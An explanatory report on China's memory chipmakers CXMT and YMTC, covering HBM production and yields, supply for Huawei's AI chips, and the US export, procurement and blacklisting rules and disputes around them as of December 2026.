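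If the president signs the bill on December 20, 2026, and the 150 days start then, allies would have until May 19, 2027. CXMT planned to start equipping its Shanghai plants in the second half of 2026, so it may already have scanners for the first lines, and it could use those five months to import whatever equipment Dutch and Japanese rules still allow. The later Shanghai lines and the second Beijing plant would be much more exposed to a sales ban. The ban would therefore have little effect on Chinese output in 2027 but could reduce it substantially from 2028.

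A servicing ban could slow production sooner, because it would affect plants that are already running. Scanners need spare parts, software and skilled adjustment, and without them a plant's output and yield would gradually fall. Chinese engineers could do some of this work, and CXMT may have stockpiled parts, so the rate of decline is uncertain.

If CXMT lost a third of its output during the shortage, its Chinese customers would have to look elsewhere for memory, so other buyers would suffer too. At CXMT's 2025 share of 9%, the loss would remove 3% of the world's DRAM bits, well over half the shortfall that Goldman Sachs estimated for 2026.

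## Whether the expansion will supply memory for China's AI chips

CXMT's new plants could make HBM as well as memory for phones and PCs, and opponents of Chinese memory fear that the plants will remove the main limit on China's output of AI chips. The expansion had done little to ease that limit by December 2026, because most of the HBM CXMT made did not work, but it probably will from 2027 on. CXMT's ordinary memory may already be more useful to Huawei than its HBM.

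### How a DRAM maker builds HBM

HBM starts as DRAM on a wafer. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each chip and fills them with copper to make vertical connections. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimeter thick and the copper is exposed. Machines stack eight or twelve of these thin chips on a base chip and join them with tiny solder bumps. Finally, a packaging company mounts the stack next to the processor on an interposer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, describes the interposer as usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring.

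The interposer is needed because HBM has so many connections. A DDR5 module has 64 data lines. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026, has 1,024, and each can carry up to 9.6 gigabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. That adds up to about 1.2 terabytes per second per stack. An eight-chip stack holds 24 gigabytes, and a twelve-chip stack holds 36.

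HBM requires good DRAM, but many companies that make good DRAM would still fail at HBM. Even when enough chips pass the stricter tests for HBM, thin chips can warp and crack under heat and pressure, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 95.6% chance of surviving, 70% of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 58% of twelve-layer stacks will.

### The December 2024 rule

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and anything more advanced. The rule also covers Samsung and SK hynix because they rely on American technology. Together with Micron they make nearly all the world's HBM, so Chinese companies lost almost their entire legal supply.

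Chinese firms had time to prepare, because Washington had signaled the ban for nine months, according to ChinaTalk's interview with SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel, *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. SemiAnalysis estimates that they accumulated about 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung before the ban, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight stacks of the older type that made up most of the stockpile, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.4 million chips.

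Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). A 910C uses two, so these were enough for about 1.45 million chips. The two stockpiles were nearly the same size, but HBM became the bottleneck because SMIC could make more processors in China, while no Chinese company could make HBM in quantity.

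Prices also suggest that HBM is scarce in China. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). A Shenzhen broker quoted in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. That figure comes from one anonymous dealer, but Reuters' sources also said that HBM cost several times more through unofficial channels.

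### How many AI chips the memory allows

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the HBM shortage to cut Huawei's output from 805,000 Ascend chips that year to about 300,000 in 2026, unless smuggling or CXMT supplied the missing memory. Epoch AI instead estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its median estimate breaks down the 2026 chips by the source of their memory.

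| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | not HBM, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Output did not collapse mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth. Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes a user's prompt. Prefill involves a lot of calculation for each byte read from memory, so slower memory slows it down less. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer, a stage in which the processor has to read the whole model repeatedly.

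Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory could come from CXMT. If so, half of Huawei's AI chips would use CXMT's ordinary DRAM, and CXMT could easily supply it. The 750,000 chips need 96 million gigabytes. CXMT earned about $8.6 billion in revenue in 2025, so even at $7.89 per gigabyte, the highest price between 2015 and 2025, it must have sold at least 1.1 billion gigabytes. Huawei's order would be at most 9% of that.

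These chips are weak, however. Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, an accelerator from 2022, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own 2026 output. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, at about half an H100 each, would provide about 0.5% as much as Nvidia's output.

Even 240,000 chips may be too many. If each has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Epoch AI assumes, they would need nearly a million 24-gigabyte stacks. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the total but not the breakdown.

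Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Together, these leads would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's total computing power output in 2028, even with the growth in Chinese HBM. That gap matters for the race with American companies, but a Chinese cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's chips will care more about how many chips Huawei can deliver.

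### Where Chinese HBM stands in December 2026

CXMT is behind the schedule that four senators warned about in 2025, which was to make HBM3 by early 2026. It had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei by late 2025, according to Han and Li in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. But in June 2026 Wang and colleagues believed it was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers would want in 2027.

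At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware called this "risk production", meaning early batches made before the process is proven. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were evaluating the memory, and Tom's Hardware suggested they could use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests went well.

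On October 28, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and a second version intended to improve yield. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests, and that the chip would probably cost more than comparable foreign products. Samsung was already selling HBM4, the next generation.

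YMTC is further behind, and its customers were still testing its first ordinary DRAM in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it is using its packaging expertise to move into HBM with local partners, and one of its suppliers told Nikkei that good DRAM and HBM were "only a matter of time". Epoch AI also counts XMC, the Wuhan chipmaker from which YMTC grew, among the sources of Huawei's Chinese HBM.

Huawei designs its own HBM and has not said who makes it. In 2025 it announced two types for the Ascend 950 series. HiBL 1.0 is a cheaper memory for prefill, and HiZQ 2.0 provides 144 gigabytes of capacity and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth for training and for generating answers, according to Wang Jing (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*. The memory in the 950PR, which Epoch AI doesn't count as HBM, is therefore probably HiBL. In a photograph said to show that chip, the memory sits too far from the processor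 to be HBM.

Huawei will present a more ambitious design at a conference in San Francisco on February 16, 2027. It has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. Huawei bonds five whole wafers directly, copper to copper, which allows much denser connections than joining separate chips with solder bumps. However, bonding whole wafers prevents a manufacturer from discarding bad chips before stacking, as it could with separate chips. If 85% of the chips on each wafer work and the defects fall at random, 44% of the stacks will have five good layers. Spare circuits could make some of the other stacks usable.

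TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says it is unclear how close Huawei's design is to commercial production. Huawei's purchasing plans suggest that Chinese supply will stay short for some time. Stan, citing The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules.

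### What a 25% yield costs

The best-known figures for CXMT's HBM3E yield, 20 to 30% compared with about 70% at SK hynix, come from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. CXMT did not respond, and later articles such as *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) repeat the figures without confirming them.

An earlier estimate gives some support to Reuters' range of 20 to 30%. In June, Wang and colleagues estimated that 35% of CXMT's chips for eight-layer HBM3 were good and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. They expected a lower yield from twelve-layer HBM3E, so Reuters' range could mean that CXMT had improved since June. Reuters' sources may also have been describing chips before stacking, in which case the share of working stacks would be lower than 20 to 30%.

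If both companies' yield figures cover finished stacks, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of good stacks (70 / 25 = 2.8). At a 30% yield it would need 2.3 times as many, and at 20% it would need 3.5 times as many.

CXMT can make up for a poor yield if it is willing to use more wafers. Wang and colleagues expect it to have 30,000 wafers per month for HBM by the end of 2026. At 400 chips per wafer, a year at that rate would give it 144 million chips to start with. At a 25% yield, 36 million of them would end up in 4.5 million working eight-layer stacks, enough for 750,000 Ascend 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each. At SK hynix's yield, the same wafers would be enough for 2.1 million.

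CXMT could therefore supply memory for several hundred thousand AI chips a year without catching up with SK hynix. At a 70% yield, it would need only about 10,700 wafers per month to supply the 750,000 chips, so its poor yield would waste the other 19,300. Those wasted wafers, which CXMT could have used to make memory for phones and PCs, are between 5 and 6% of the total capacity forecast for the end of 2026.

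### Does ordinary memory help HBM or compete with it?

Kong, an academic at the National University of Singapore, expects a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which state investment, orders from Chinese companies and demand from foreign firms such as Apple help Chinese chipmakers move up to more advanced products (quoted in a Fortune article reposted by the Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Opponents of Apple's plan assume much the same when they say that buying ordinary memory from CXMT would help China's AI chips.

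CXMT's practice with ordinary DRAM probably does carry over to HBM, because the basic process for making the chips is the same. Each defect it eliminates on a line for phone memory could help with HBM too. Going by Wang and colleagues' estimates, CXMT seems to lose more HBM at the wafer stage than in stacking, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise its overall yield only from 25% to 35%, whereas raising the share of good chips from 35% to 70% would bring the overall yield to 49% even with no improvement in stacking. Stacking will matter more when CXMT moves to twelve layers, and making ordinary memory provides little practice at it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* also warns that assembly could limit supply even if CXMT has suitable chips.

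Extra profit would do much less for CXMT's HBM production. The company earned 54 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a lack of cash seems unlikely to be holding that production back. Wang and colleagues note that CXMT's listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same wafers, and in 2026 HBM was the worse use of them. Server DRAM cost about $14 per gigabyte in February. With the contract price rises since then, it would cost about $30 by the end of the year. At the broker's price of $4,000, a smuggled 24-gigabyte stack of HBM3E costs $167 per gigabyte, 5.6 times that year-end price. But if HBM needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory at a 70% yield, it needs 8.4 times as much at 25%. A wafer of HBM would then bring in about a third less than a wafer of ordinary memory, even at the broker's price. On these assumptions,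 HBM would bring in more per wafer once its yield passed about 38%.

The Chinese government may not wait for that. Wang and colleagues assume it will push CXMT to allocate more wafers to HBM than the company otherwise would. The table below shows their forecasts in wafers per month at the end of each year, with the remainder in the last column.

| Year | CXMT's total | For HBM | For ordinary DRAM |
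|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 320,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 365,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

HBM takes 40% of the wafers CXMT adds over the three years, and more than half of those added in 2028. Ordinary memory still grows by 54%, so demand from China's AI chips would slow but not stop the easing of the shortage for phone and PC makers. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a post on a personal website, says CXMT was already shifting about 60,000 wafers per month to HBM3 in May. That is hard to reconcile with CXMT still preparing limited production of HBM3E in late October.

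CXMT should have more reason to use its wafers to make HBM for AI chips when ordinary DRAM gets cheaper, because it will give up less income by doing so. TrendForce expects prices to start falling in 2028, and CXMT will also have more wafers by then.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H200

China can also legally get HBM that comes attached to American processors the US government allows Nvidia to sell there. On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department released new license conditions for chips such as the H200, an older Nvidia accelerator that uses HBM3E. An exporter has to certify that its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from those customers.

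John Moolenaar praised the condition the next day in a letter to Howard Lutnick, but argued that the DRAM shortage might make it impossible to meet. According to the letter, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock (House Select Committee on China (2026)). Nvidia would have to build the rest with memory that could otherwise go into its newer Blackwell chips for American buyers.

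Making another 1.3 million H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would take about 183 million gigabytes of HBM3E. That is enough for roughly 950,000 Blackwell accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, or about a sixth of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. Moolenaar's argument is weaker for the 700,000 H200s in stock, because those chips already had their memory.

The condition, as quoted in Moolenaar's letter, doesn't mention memory. An HBM shortage would violate it only by delaying an American order, but the condition covers "any delay" to existing or new orders, which is hard to avoid when memory is scarce. A month earlier, Moolenaar had also argued against selling advanced chips to China because it would undercut the American lead in AI, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025).

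Sales on this scale would do far more for Chinese AI than CXMT's HBM could in 2026. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so two million of them would provide more than twice the processing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. They would also contain about 12 times as much HBM as the 240,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects will use Chinese memory.

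## What US rules forbid and what Washington did in 2026

American companies can buy memory from China without permission, although they need a license to sell advanced AI chips there. Throughout 2026, US law let Apple and HP buy standard chips from CXMT and YMTC and sell devices containing them to consumers anywhere. It restricted sending the two chipmakers technical information and selling products with their chips to the federal government. News reports often confuse these rules, partly because Washington keeps several lists of Chinese companies with different legal effects.

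### Buying the chips

Both companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list. Being listed can damage a company's reputation but does not by itself make it illegal to deal with the company, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026).

YMTC is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may send to YMTC but not what they may buy from it. Stanciuc points out that Apple can buy standard memory from either company.

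Adding CXMT to the Entity List would therefore not stop Apple from buying its chips. Apple still had reasons to want an assurance that Commerce would not list the company. A listing could make it harder for CXMT to get American parts and materials for its older lines, which might interrupt deliveries. It would also make the purchases harder to defend politically.

### Sending technical information

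The license requirement for supplying advanced chip plants in China also covers controlled blueprints and technical information, according to the Bloomberg article posted by the Office of Senator Banks. It applies to CXMT's advanced plants and, because YMTC is on the Entity List, to all of YMTC's plants.

If 3% of a batch of CXMT's phone memory chips failed at high temperature in Apple's tests, Apple could reject the batch and buy elsewhere. But its engineers would probably need a license to send CXMT a design change that would fix the fault, and the Commerce Department would probably refuse it. The seven senators who wrote to Apple in July asked what it had already shared with CXMT while testing its chips.

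Stanciuc argues that this rule gives Commerce no power over Apple, because a buyer of standard parts has no designs to share. That is true only if Apple can use standard parts without much redesign, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Selling to the government

Two laws limit what the government may buy. Section 805 of the 2024 defense act applies only to Pentagon contracts and relies on the 1260H list. Its first stage took effect on June 30, 2026, and stops the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or companies they control. The law firm Cleary (2026) expected this to have little immediate effect. CXMT sells almost entirely within China, so the Pentagon probably wasn't buying from it directly.

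The second stage, from June 30, 2027, will also ban contracts for goods that include a listed company's products, even if the contractor bought them through several suppliers. Contractors can ask for more time, but they must show that a waiver would serve the national interest. They must also submit a market analysis and a plan for phasing out the listed supplier (Edwards, *Pentagon Launches Section 805 Website for Defense Industry Guidance*, 2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the defense industry, warned that companies would find the process "painful" if they waited until 2027 to apply (Federal News Network, *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect*, 2026).

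Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act applies to all executive agencies and does not depend on the Pentagon's list. It names CXMT, YMTC and the contract chipmaker SMIC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). From December 23, 2027, agencies may not buy electronics that contain these companies' chips.

In February, the council that writes federal purchasing rules published a proposal for carrying out the ban, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (FAR Council, 2026). Companies would have to look into where their chips came from and certify that the products they offered the government contained none from the three firms. The ban would apply even to an order for a single laptop. A contractor that later discovered a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it, although the law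 allows up to 60 days.

For critical systems, the ban also covers equipment that merely works with a device containing a banned chip. The council's example is a ground station that controls a drone with such a chip.

The council expects the rule to cost $530 million in its first year and about $1.9 billion over ten years. Contractors and other private parties would bear about 97% of the total.

The proposal would let agencies keep equipment they already own when the ban begins and continue to maintain it with spare parts that contain the chips. Until December 23, 2028, agencies may also buy commercial products for which no alternative source exists. This last exception would seldom help the seller of a laptop with CXMT memory, because agencies could buy a similar laptop with Samsung memory.

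An agency head can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time if compliant products are unavailable when needed or prohibitively expensive, and if the waiver would not endanger national security. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to start falling only in 2028, so some agencies might be able to justify a waiver in the ban's first months.

A company would have to certify only what it offers the government, so HP could sell notebooks with CXMT memory in shops and notebooks with Samsung memory to agencies. But the proposal would also require some contractors to tell their other customers when a product contains the three companies' chips. HP and Acer have said very little publicly about using CXMT's memory, so such a rule could matter to them even where buying that memory is legal.

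The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Question | CXMT | YMTC |
|---|---|---|
| May a US company buy its standard chips? | yes | yes |
| May a US company send it controlled technical information? | only with a license for its advanced plants, which Commerce usually refuses | only with a license for any plant, which Commerce usually refuses |
| May a US company sell the government a product containing its chips? | generally yes, until the 2027 bans | generally yes, until the 2027 bans |

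### One laptop, three buyers

HP could legally buy standard DRAM from CXMT, build it into laptops, and sell them to consumers in Germany or the United States, as long as it shared no controlled information with CXMT. Neither of the 2027 bans would change this. HP's decision to keep such laptops out of the United States goes further than the law requires, but it reduces the risk that a reseller will later include one in a government order.

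The Pentagon could also buy the laptop in December 2026. The first stage of Section 805 bans contracts with CXMT, but this contract would be with HP, and Section 5949 will not yet be in force. King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* describes a separate restriction on computers from manufacturers that China owns or controls. It would not affect HP because it depends on who makes the computer, not the memory inside.

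The second stage of Section 805, which takes effect on June 30, 2027, seems to cover the laptop because it contains a listed company's product. But the law has exceptions, including one for existing contracts, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. If another exception covers components, HP may still be able to sell the laptop to the Pentagon.

That uncertainty would last less than six months, because starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 will bar the Pentagon and other agencies from buying the laptop unless an exception or waiver applies. The Pentagon could keep any of the laptops it had already bought.

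### The lists of February and June

On February 13, 2026, a new version of the 1260H list appeared on the website of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and left out CXMT and YMTC. About an hour later, a withdrawal notice replaced it, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The notice said an agency had requested the withdrawal but gave no reason. The list reappeared the next day and disappeared again that evening, according to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026).

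The Pentagon announced another version of the list on June 8, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Like the February version, it added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, but it also included CXMT and YMTC, which DLA Piper found was the only notable difference. The list grew from 134 companies to 188 even though the Pentagon removed ten, so it must have added about 64.

By June 2026, CXMT had been on the Pentagon's list continuously since January 2025, as Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) makes clear. YMTC was on the January 2025 list too, and neither company had come off because the February notice never took effect. Some accounts nevertheless say that the Pentagon put CXMT back on the list in June. *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the Pentagon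 "formally relisted" the company.

The withdrawn notice shows that the Pentagon had prepared to drop both companies only four months before it decided to keep them. CXMT can use this to argue that the decision was arbitrary. The Pentagon can answer that an agency may change its mind before a decision takes effect, and that the June list, unlike the January 2025 list, gave a short reason for including each company.

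Nobody has explained publicly why the Pentagon changed course. Reuters noted in February that a new list might antagonize Beijing after the October 2025 trade truce between Trump and Xi and ahead of Trump's expected visit to China in April. That could explain why the Pentagon waited until June to add Alibaba and the others, but not why it kept CXMT and YMTC on the list, since dropping them would have pleased Beijing. Pressure from Congress is a plausible reason, but there is no direct evidence for it.

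### How the Pentagon's list affects other rules

The list itself bans nothing, but Congress and federal agencies keep attaching consequences to it. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with companies that employ lobbyists who also represent listed firms. If HP and CXMT hired the same lobbying firm, HP could lose its Pentagon business. Lobbying firms have to choose between CXMT and any client that sells to the Pentagon, which makes it harder for CXMT to lobby in Washington.

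The list could also affect CXMT's shares, which began trading in Shanghai in July. Cleary explains that a 2025 law requires the president to report every two years on whether companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list belong on a separate Treasury list. Americans may not trade the shares of companies on the Treasury list. The president therefore has to consider CXMT for the Treasury list, but being on the Pentagon's list does not automatically put it there.

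Foreign companies that buy from CXMT might also face a disadvantage when investing in the United States. The Treasury has proposed a program to speed up security reviews for frequent foreign investors. As currently proposed, the program would exclude investors that put components from a listed company into products they supply to others. The Taiwanese companies Acer and Asus could therefore lose access to faster reviews by using CXMT's memory. They could still buy the chips and invest through the ordinary process.

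### The lawsuits

YMTC sued the Pentagon in December 2025 to get off the list, according to Caixin Global's timeline, and argued that it had no ties to the Chinese military. The February notice would have removed YMTC, but the June list still included it.

CXMT's August suit names the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and two other officials, including Cadenazzi, as defendants. The Pentagon declined to comment on the case, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). Neither CXMT nor YMTC is known to have won a ruling by early December.

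A company can get partial relief much sooner, as Alibaba did. It sued in June, soon after the Pentagon listed it, and on July 5 a federal court in California ordered the Pentagon to temporarily stop applying the lobbying ban to it. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026), a memo to its contracting officers, told them to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. The relief was due to end when the court ruled on Alibaba's request for an injunction or 60 days after the hearing, whichever came first. The order is therefore weak evidence of whether Alibaba, let alone CXMT, will win its case.

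Xiaomi got off the Pentagon's list in 2021 by suing, as Evertiq notes, but that listing was made under an older law. The current law lets the Pentagon list a company as a "military-civil fusion contributor" even if the army neither owns nor controls it. CXMT may therefore have a harder case, because showing that it sells only civilian chips would not rule out that label.

A complete victory would free CXMT from Section 805 and the lobbying ban, and probably reassure foreign customers. But Section 5949 names CXMT directly, so federal agencies would still have to stop buying its chips in December 2027. The export rules would also still apply, because they depend on what its plants make. The same is true for YMTC, which would also remain on the Entity List.

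### Lutnick's objection and the reported approval

The Commerce Department took a softer line than the Pentagon, at least formally. In June, Reuters reported that the administration had held off on adding CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, although officials had flagged them as security risks. By November, Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade, according to *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026). The October 2025 trade truce was probably one reason for the pause.

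On August 14, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly opposed Apple's plan to buy Chinese memory. "The Trump administration is not in favor of that," he told The Wall Street Journal, adding that there had to be other solutions to the shortage. He said he had told Apple this "plainly."

Lutnick's statement did not change what Apple could legally do. Stanciuc concludes that he had no way to enforce it. That is true under the export rules, but Commerce can also ban deals in foreign technology that it considers a security risk, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It had not used that power against either memory maker. Apple also had to consider that it might need the administration's goodwill on tariffs and other matters.

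Ten days after Lutnick's remarks, Micron's shares fell on a report that the administration would let Apple buy from CXMT and YMTC after all. Evans (2026), in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, traces the report to a WCCFTech article that relied heavily on a single social media post. Apple would supposedly use the chips only in products sold in China, and the administration would confirm the deal after Xi's visit to the United States in September, as an inducement to Beijing.

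This approval remains unconfirmed, and it is unclear what it would have covered, since Apple did not need permission to buy standard chips. The administration could have promised to keep CXMT off the Entity List or licensed Apple to share technical information, but the report mentioned neither. The report also contradicted what Lutnick had just said on the record. Trump could have overruled him, but one social media post is weak evidence that he did.

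Before the September summit, Bloomberg expected Trump and Xi to discuss export controls on chips and rare earths. Any understanding they may have reached about memory had produced no visible change by November. CXMT was still on the Pentagon's list but had not been added to the Entity List, and senators were still asking Lutnick to act against it. Apple is not known to have received the assurance it wanted.

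### Why the policy was inconsistent

The administration had several conflicting goals. One was to limit the rise in consumer prices, which the shortage made harder. The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer* (2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, warned in April that memory costs would increasingly affect the company's business, and that Dell and HP had already raised their prices. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites some estimates that data centers would take 50 to 70% of all the memory chips made in 2026. Letting Apple buy from CXMT was one of the few responses that needed neither public money nor a new plant.

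But Washington had also spent heavily to bring memory production home, and the seven senators warned that other buyers would follow Apple's lead.

Security officials had flagged CXMT as a risk regardless of how its chips affected prices. Putting the company on the Entity List, the obvious response, would have endangered the truce with Beijing, which controls much of the world's supply of rare earths. It also would not have stopped Apple from buying CXMT's chips, so it would have helped supporters of domestic plants less than they seemed to expect.

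This helps explain the decisions of 2026. Keeping CXMT and YMTC on the Pentagon's list satisfied some of the companies' critics without confronting Beijing with a new restriction on either one. Leaving CXMT off the Entity List protected the truce. Lutnick's objection discouraged Apple without a formal ban that China could retaliate against or a court could overturn. Nobody in the administration has described these decisions as a plan, and the February reversal suggests that officials were partly improvising.

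The ambiguity made planning harder for the companies that needed memory. Williams (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, writes that American companies looking for ordinary DRAM have to weigh their short-term needs against longer-term considerations. Under a clear ban, they could have planned around the three big makers, and clear approval would have let them sign longer contracts with CXMT. Without either, a company could spend two quarters qualifying CXMT's chips and then find it could no longer use them.

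### The bans that lawmakers want

Lawmakers have proposed purchase bans that differ widely in scope. The purchasing ban in the July letter from John Moolenaar and George Whitesides would not have stopped HP from selling a notebook with CXMT memory to a US consumer. *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (Shilov, 2026) presents the letter as a demand to ban imports, which would be a broader measure.

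Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further on November 12. In a letter to Lutnick, he urged Commerce to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology, writing that the company "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority". A market ban could stop HP from selling the notebook in Boston, but whether it also stopped sales in Berlin would depend on how Commerce wrote it. The parts of the letter that Shepardson quotes do not mention YMTC, and a ban on CXMT alone might leave American companies free to buy YMTC's flash memory.

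His letter came as members of both parties were criticizing Lutnick for being too lenient on chip exports to China, which may make it harder for Lutnick to give Apple the assurance it wants. A White House official said Trump still had complete confidence in Lutnick.

Meanwhile, Congress was close to finishing the annual defense bill, which was due to include three measures on exports to China. They would limit sales of AI chips, require companies to track the chips they ship abroad, and restrict chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that negotiators had softened the equipment measure so that companies such as ASML could service restricted machines in China with US permission. As Faisal describes them, none of the three measures would stop an American company from buying Chinese memory.

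The bill's full text was not yet public on December 4, so it could still contain a smaller provision on memory. If it does not, and Commerce does not act on Cotton's letter, the next change for companies that use CXMT's or YMTC's chips will come on June 30, 2027, when the second stage of the Pentagon's ban begins.
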